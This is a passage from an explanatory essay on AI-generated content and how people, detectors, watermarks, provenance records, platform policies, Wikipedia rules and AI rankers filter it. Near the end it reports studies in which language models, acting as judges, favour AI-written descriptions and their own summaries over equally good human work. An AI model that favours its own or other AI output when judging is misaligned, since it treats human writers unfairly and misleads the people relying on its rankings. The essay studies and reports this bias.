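The result is encouraging for good newspapers, but a quiz with three pairs of pictures is very different from years of exposure to AI slop. The quiz came from the newspaper itself and may have reminded loyal readers why they subscribed. It didn't raise the price they said they would pay, and a survey of a different sample in February 2026 found no effect on worry or trust. Less loyal readers might react differently. *It's All Fake News* (2025) cites earlier research in which people who grew sceptical of the news media turned to alternative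 channels. The registered plan for *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* describes a larger test, with about 150,000 subscribers of a German news outlet.

### Relying on familiar names

The survey answers in the German experiment suggest that readers already depend heavily on the name of a source. On a scale from 0 to 3, people who took the geography quiz rated their trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* at 2.9 on average and in Germany's public broadcasters at 2.8. The tabloid *Bild* and Instagram each got about 0.8, and TikTok and X about 0.3. The participants were *Süddeutsche Zeitung* subscribers, who aren't typical Germans, but these gaps are far larger than the effect of the quiz. Most people also get their news from a few familiar outlets, which was one of the arguments against worrying about extra supply.

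Saunders (2026), in *Anyone Can Make Knowledge Now, but Who Can Answer for It?*, expects people to judge by names wherever checking the work is impractical. He borrows an example from the mathematician Terence Tao. When a hard problem took six months to solve, the author would usually spend another month writing up the solution properly. If AI cuts the solving to a day but the writing only to three weeks, many people won't bother with a careful write-up. In Tao's made-up numbers, solutions increase from 100 to 5,000 and careful write-ups from 90 to 500, so the chance that a randomly picked paper is a careful one falls from 90% to 10%.

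If each of the original 90 careful papers had a different author, a reader could read only those 90 people. That saves a lot of effort and gives authors and newspapers a reason to protect their reputations. But the reader would miss the other 410 careful papers, many of them perhaps by people who could never have solved such problems before. A good reputation also doesn't guarantee any particular article, as the AI text on the opinion pages of leading American newspapers shows.

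General distrust can also hurt reliable outlets. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency's photo or an AI imitation. The choice of picture made little difference to how many people wanted the outlet's newsletter. But people who thought the picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, even when the photo was real, and many people suspected the real photo. Suspicion may not explain the whole gap, since people who already disliked the outlet may have been quicker to suspect its photo.

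People may also become suspicious simply because they know that AI-generated content is around. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with human-written Airbnb profiles. Telling people that AI had written a profile lowered their trust only if they believed they were looking at a mix of human and AI profiles, and most of the web is now a similar mix of human and AI content.

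Most people say they value AI-generated news less than human-written news, according to a Reuters Institute survey cited in The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as AI generated*. But they can react differently to a particular text, as the experiment with policy messages showed.

### Checking habits

Most readers probably don't need to be more suspicious. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite an analysis of 67 papers that found people are more likely to doubt true news than to believe false news. In the bribery experiment by Clark and Lewandowsky, a general reminder that deepfakes exist lowered the guilt rating for a real, unedited confession from 2.18 to 1.49. A good habit should make people better at telling true reports from false ones, and *Echoes of Doubt* sets out to judge lessons about generative AI by that standard.

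Better evidence supports checking what other sources say about a website, although the best-known study is older than ChatGPT. The education researchers Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched historians, Stanford students and professional fact-checkers judge unfamiliar websites. Many of the historians and students stayed on the page and trusted a professional design or scholarly tone. The fact-checkers soon left the page to look up the organisation behind the site, and they reached better conclusions in less time.

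Checking what other sources say about a page should work for AI-generated text too, because it doesn't depend on how well the page is written. Anyone can generate a polished "About us" page for an invented clinic, but getting hospitals, regulators and newspapers to mention the clinic is much harder. The other sources have to be independent, so a reader learns more from the original document or a reporter who was there than from several rewrites of one page.

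Asking a chatbot is quicker, and people take its judgments seriously. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025), participants' ratings of headlines followed ChatGPT's labels, which ranged from "accurate" to "inaccurate", though their political views also affected the ratings. Asking a chatbot helps only when its answer is right, so for an important claim it makes sense to open at least one of the sources it cites.

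Readers can't check everything they see. At two minutes each, checking 50 items a day would take an hour and 40 minutes. They can more realistically check a claim they are about to act on, such as the dose of a medicine, and skip items like funny cat videos. Looking up a website also reveals little if nobody has written about it yet, because an honest beginner's site then looks much like a content farm. The reader has to check the claim itself, which takes longer, or find another source.

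## What platforms and software can filter out

Readers can check only a few claims a day, so they depend on platforms and software to remove or hide most of the poor material first. Most filters judge quality indirectly, using signs that are easier to check and tend to go with it, such as who made the item or how quickly its publisher uploads.

| What the filter tests | What goes in | What comes out | Where it fails |
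|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | The text, or a hidden mark or record in the file | An estimate or statement that AI made it | Useful AI material and poor human material |
| Behaviour | Upload rates, links between accounts, listening patterns | Accounts or items that look like spam | Honest people who publish a lot, and spammers who don't |
| Audience response | Ratings, reports, viewing time | A score or a place in a ranking | New items and faked responses |
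| The content itself | The item, which an AI model reads | A summary, score or ranking | Claims the model can't check, and its own biases |

### Detectors on single documents

Researchers estimating how much of the web is AI-generated can adjust for a detector's error rate without knowing which texts it misclassified, but a teacher or editor needs to know whether the detector is right about one particular text.

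The best detectors are nearly always right when a text was written entirely by a person or entirely by an AI model. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 36,427 documents from 24 public collections. Pangram's latest detector caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts and flagged none of 9,687 human texts in English. Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Carbon, given a single prompt, also caught 97% and flagged one human text. One of the researchers works at Pangram, but independent tests of earlier versions gave similar results. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pangram caught 98.3% of fully AI-generated peer reviews and flagged no human ones, while its competitor GPTZero caught 95.8% and flagged 1% of the human reviews.

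General-purpose models can also explain their verdicts, which gives an accused writer something to contest. The explanations are not always sound: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes used an early date mentioned in a text as evidence that the text must predate chatbots. When it did this with AI-written texts based on human ideas, its accuracy fell from 80% to 35%.

A detector can also become outdated as soon as a new model is released. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 language models rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. A since-retired version of Pangram's detector wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 original abstracts, but it missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a newer model from Meta. The rewrites were harder to detect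 than the fully AI-generated texts in the other tests, perhaps because they restated points a person had made.

Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors. When they ran 23 side by side, one for each model, the detectors caught nearly all the rewrites but wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts, because each detector added its own false alarms. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

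Text that a person wrote and AI then edited is even harder to classify, partly because there is no agreed right answer. Saha and colleagues asked AI models to improve only the grammar, flow and clarity of human reviews, which many conferences allow. Pangram labelled 3.1% of the results as AI-generated, and GPTZero 3.4%. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same two detectors flagged 38% to 80% of AI-refined abstracts. That study asked for a freer rewrite and counted every score of at least 0.5 as a flag, whereas Saha and colleagues didn't count the label "mixed". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found few false positives among essays from before ChatGPT until it counted "mixed" labels too.

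Rewriting AI-generated text can make it much harder to detect. A student who openly uses AI to polish an essay may therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who sets out to deceive.

Short texts give a detector less evidence. If a detector averages independent clues from each word, its random error is twice as large for a 100-word text as for a 400-word one. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) says that most detectors come with a recommended minimum length, and that the detection company Turnitin found more false positives among non-native writers only in texts under 300 words.

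Non-native writers' risk of being falsely flagged depends heavily on the detector. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 free detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT, and false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. After a professional editor edited the English, the rate fell from 16.7% to 7.6% with one detector and rose from 25.2% to 31.6% with another, though the writers and their ideas were the same. (One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.) To be worth recommending, a detector must also catch AI-generated text. Binoculars flagged none of the unedited manuscripts, but Nakajima and Mizuno found that it missed more than two thirds of every model's rewrites.

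### Why small error rates still matter

The NeurIPS conference received more than 75,000 reviews in 2025. Saha and colleagues calculate that a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce 75 wrongful accusations, and 3% would produce 2,250.

As with any filter, the share of accusations that are wrong also depends on how common the offence is. Suppose 30,000 of the 75,000 reviewers used AI only to polish their reviews, as the rules allowed, and 15,000 let it write the whole review. At the rates Saha and colleagues measured, Pangram would flag about 14,750 of the fully AI-generated reviews and 930 of the polished ones, so about 6% of accusations would be wrong. If only 1,500 reviewers had let AI write the whole review, Pangram would still flag 930 polished reviews, and 39% of accusations would be wrong.

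Detectors can be used more safely on longer documents, because a detector is unlikely to be wrong about half the passages in a paper unless the author's style causes errors throughout. In 2026, NeurIPS rejected 178 submissions to its position paper track, 18.4% of the total, because the detector Pangram had flagged a large part of their text as AI-generated.

Using a chatbot as a detector can also compromise anonymity. Desai and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 anonymous, unpublished reviews from 2020, and it correctly named the reviewer for 55% of them. An editor who pastes a review into a chatbot to check for AI could learn who wrote it.

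### Watermarks and provenance records

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a generator adds to its own output. In a method that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, a secret key splits the vocabulary into a green half and a red half before each word, and the model slightly favours green words. Readers don't notice because the split keeps changing. Someone with the key can detect the watermark by counting green words. A person who writes 200 words will use about 100 green ones, and the chance of using 140 or more is less than one in ten million.

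A text watermark is weak when the model has little choice of words, as in a short factual answer or a line of code. Extensive rewriting weakens it too. A test for Google's watermark can't identify text from another company's model, because each key detects only its own watermark. People who run an open model on their own computer can leave the watermark out.

A provenance record is information attached to a file about its origin and editing history. The main standard, C2PA, adds a digital signature, so software can check whether the record has changed since a camera or editing program created it.

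The signature can't help with a file that has no record. An AI-generated picture may lack one because the generator never added it, or because somebody took a screenshot or uploaded the picture to a service that strips it. Most genuine photographs lack one too, because most cameras don't create them. Suppose 300 of 1,000 pictures are AI-generated and half of those have a record, as do 35 of the 700 genuine photographs. The records identify 150 AI pictures, but the other 150 are among the 815 files without a record, and nothing distinguishes them from the 665 genuine photographs there. This limit is serious because people tend to treat a missing AI label as a sign of truth.

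A valid record doesn't make a picture's caption true. A genuine photograph of a 2019 flood can have a valid record and still mislead people if it is captioned as yesterday's flood.

Platforms also have to use the records they receive. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) identifies nine social media platforms that look for watermarks or provenance records, but cites a study in which platforms often failed to label AI-generated content that carried them.

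### Removing spam by behaviour

Platforms can filter uploads by account behaviour without deciding who made them. If one account uploads 5,000 songs in a week, or 40 accounts share a bank account, a platform has good reason to suspect spam, however good the songs sound. Better language models don't weaken this test, though spammers can adapt by uploading less from each account.

Spotify announced in September 2025 that it had removed more than 75 million spam tracks in twelve months, or about 205,000 a day. Deezer was receiving far fewer AI-generated tracks a day, so many of Spotify's removals were probably older tracks or spam made without AI. Spotify's definition of spam includes duplicates and very short tracks, whether or not they were made with AI. The total doesn't show how much spam remains or how many honest musicians had a track removed by mistake.

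YouTube has removed whole channels of AI slop. Removing a channel can delete thousands of videos with one decision, including any good ones, but the owner may be able to open another channel the next day.

### What the platforms' rules cover

Gao and colleagues collected the published rules of 40 popular social media platforms between April and June 2025. Twenty-seven of the platforms had rules on AI-generated content, mostly about deception, illegal material and labels. Only five restricted AI-generated posts that broke no other rule, and six limited how people could earn money from them. Gao and colleagues conclude that platforms generally lack rules about quality.

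The stricter platforms mostly depend on people's own knowledge or creative work. The programming forum Stack Overflow banned AI-generated answers, partly because anyone who wanted one could ask a chatbot directly. Yelp banned AI-written reviews. The blogging site Medium allowed AI-generated articles but didn't recommend them widely or let their authors charge for them. Thirteen platforms applied AI labels automatically, but Gao and colleagues found only two that let people appeal against a wrong label.

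Platforms also have a conflict of interest, because 17 of the 40 offered their own AI tools. A company that encourages its users to generate videos has less reason to hide the results. Most platforms also earn money when people watch. Removing AI slop reduces advertising revenue if the slop makes people watch for longer, but has little effect if they would watch something else instead. The conflict doesn't prove that any platform is too lenient, but it is a good reason for outside checks on what platforms remove.

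### When creators admit to using AI

Many platforms ask creators to declare their use of AI, but creators who do so honestly may lose viewers. Suppose a video earns its maker $100 without an AI label and $80 with one. If the maker hides the use of AI and the platform finds out, the video earns only $50. With a 30% chance of detection, hiding it earns $85 on average, which is more than the $80 from labeling it. Disclosure pays better only if the chance of detection is above 40%. A $50 fine on top of the lost earnings lowers that threshold to 20%, but it makes every false accusation more expensive for an honest creator.

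In a model with these incentives, Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, find that a platform profits from requiring disclosure only when both the value of AI-generated content and the savings from making it are moderate. The requirement mainly discourages people from using AI when AI content is poor, and labels and penalties discourage work that viewers would have valued when it is very good. As AI improves, the most profitable policy moves from strict enforcement to partial checks, and finally to no checks.

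In the model, disclosure lowers creators' total gains even when it raises the platform's profit. The model is theoretical and describes what is best for the platform, which may not be best for viewers. A platform could profitably stop requiring labels while many viewers still wanted them.

### Wikipedia's stricter approach

Wikipedia carries no advertising, and volunteers write most of its rules, which have become stricter in stages. In August 2025, editors of the English edition let administrators delete some AI-generated articles without the usual seven-day discussion. An article qualifies if it contains a phrase that a chatbot addressed to its user, such as "Here is your article about…", according to heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*. Such a phrase suggests that nobody read the text before posting it. An article also qualifies if it has plainly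 invented references. One editor, quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*, argued that the ability to generate bogus content quickly is a problem without a way "to delete it just as quickly."

Under a Wikipedia guideline of 24 November 2025, reprinted in Willison (2025), editors were not supposed to use AI to generate new articles from scratch, but the guideline didn't cover AI-generated additions to existing ones. Editors closed this gap on 20 March 2026 by prohibiting the use of language models "to generate or rewrite article content" (404 Media, *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*). The vote was 40 to 2, according to Quartz. Editors may still use AI to copyedit their own writing, if it adds no content, and to help translate articles from a language they know well.

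Under the rule, editors should not act on writing style alone, because some people naturally write like a chatbot. Wikipedia therefore also relies on evidence about an editor's behaviour. Its guideline *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content* applies to people with an established history of AI use who are now blocked or inactive. Other editors may undo a series of their changes without reviewing each one if the changes fit the timing and pattern of edits that were very likely AI-generated. Anyone may restore the text, but must first check it against its sources and take responsibility for it.

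Letting volunteers remove AI-generated text without verifying it shifts the checking to whoever wants to keep the text. Suppose somebody has added 200 AI-generated paragraphs and each takes 15 minutes to verify. Other volunteers would need 50 hours to check them all, but only an hour or two to remove them. If 40 of the paragraphs were accurate, readers lose those too unless somebody decides they are worth verifying.

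Wikipedia can accept this loss more easily than a court or a welfare office could, because nobody has a right to a paragraph in an encyclopedia. Since September 2026, the English edition's visual editor has also warned people who paste text containing hidden data from a chatbot, but it can't detect chatbot text this way if the data has been removed.

### Ratings and reports

Platforms can also rely on reports from readers. LinkedIn, for example, has added a button for reporting slop. Reports require little from the platform, and readers can flag problems that software misses, such as a tedious post. But somebody has to read the item before reporting it. People may also report a post because they dislike its author, and they can't report a mistake they don't notice.

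Ratings are also easy to fake with AI. If a shop has 40 reviews with an average of 4.2 stars, five false one-star reviews lower the average to 3.8. The same five reviews would barely change the average of a shop with 1,000 reviews.

In *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026) looked for signs of AI-written reviews on Trustpilot, a site where customers rate companies. They compared reviews from the week before and the week after each of ten OpenAI price cuts or model releases in 2023 and 2024, and did not use a detector. Some reviews are verified, meaning Trustpilot can link them to a real transaction. AI should affect unverified reviews more, because anyone can write them.

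After these events, the average rating of unverified reviews fell by 0.017 stars and the share with one star rose by about a third of a percentage point, both relative to verified reviews. New models accounted for most of the change. Lerman and colleagues suggest that companies were using AI more to attack their competitors than to praise themselves. But Trustpilot says it removes about 6% of reviews as fake, mostly with software that looks for suspicious behaviour. If it removes false praise more effectively than false attacks, the remaining reviews would show the same pattern.

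The evidence that AI caused the change is indirect. Reviews did not become significantly more numerous or more alike, although Lerman and colleagues expected AI-written ones to resemble each other. The lack of response to price cuts is less surprising, because even at March 2023 prices, generating a typical 33-word review cost about a hundredth of a cent. The study measures only short-term changes, so it can't be used to estimate what share of reviews AI wrote.

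### AI as the reader

An AI assistant can read the content itself, and much faster than a person can. A person needs about 84 minutes to read twenty 1,000-word articles, but less than a minute to read a 200-word summary of them.

After searching the web to answer a question, an AI assistant typically cuts the pages it finds into passages. Ranking software scores each passage by the words it shares with the question, or by how close the two are in meaning. The language model then writes an answer from the few passages with the highest scores. This process mainly tests relevance, so a false passage that answers the question directly can outrank an accurate one that begins with three qualifications. Passages that rank too low never reach the model. The model may also leave an important exception out of its answer.

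Language models are also biased when they judge text. In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito and colleagues had models choose between two products, two scientific papers or two films, one described by a person and the other by a model. The models chose the item with the AI-written description more often than human judges did. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models tended to rate their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. Models that were better at recognising their own writing favoured it more.

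These experiments used models that are several generations old, and newer ones may be less biased. But newer models are good at recognising AI writing. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If the bias persists, people who let a chatbot rewrite their product descriptions or job applications will have an advantage whenever another chatbot ranks them. Everyone else would then have a reason to do the same, even though the rewriting wouldn't make the texts more accurate.

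Judging whether an idea is worth pursuing seems to be much harder for AI than recognising who wrote it. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs about AI safety research. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. The 60% may be partly luck. Random guessing would match the experts on at least that many pairs (about 55) roughly 4% of the time, and testing more models makes it likelier that one of them scores that high by chance. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored near 50% and one scored below that.

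AI scores matched ICLR's decisions to accept or reject papers more often, but some of the rejected papers must have had obvious faults, which are easier to spot than a promising idea. A research funder could therefore use a model to find incomplete or careless proposals, but should not use it to choose among the good ones.
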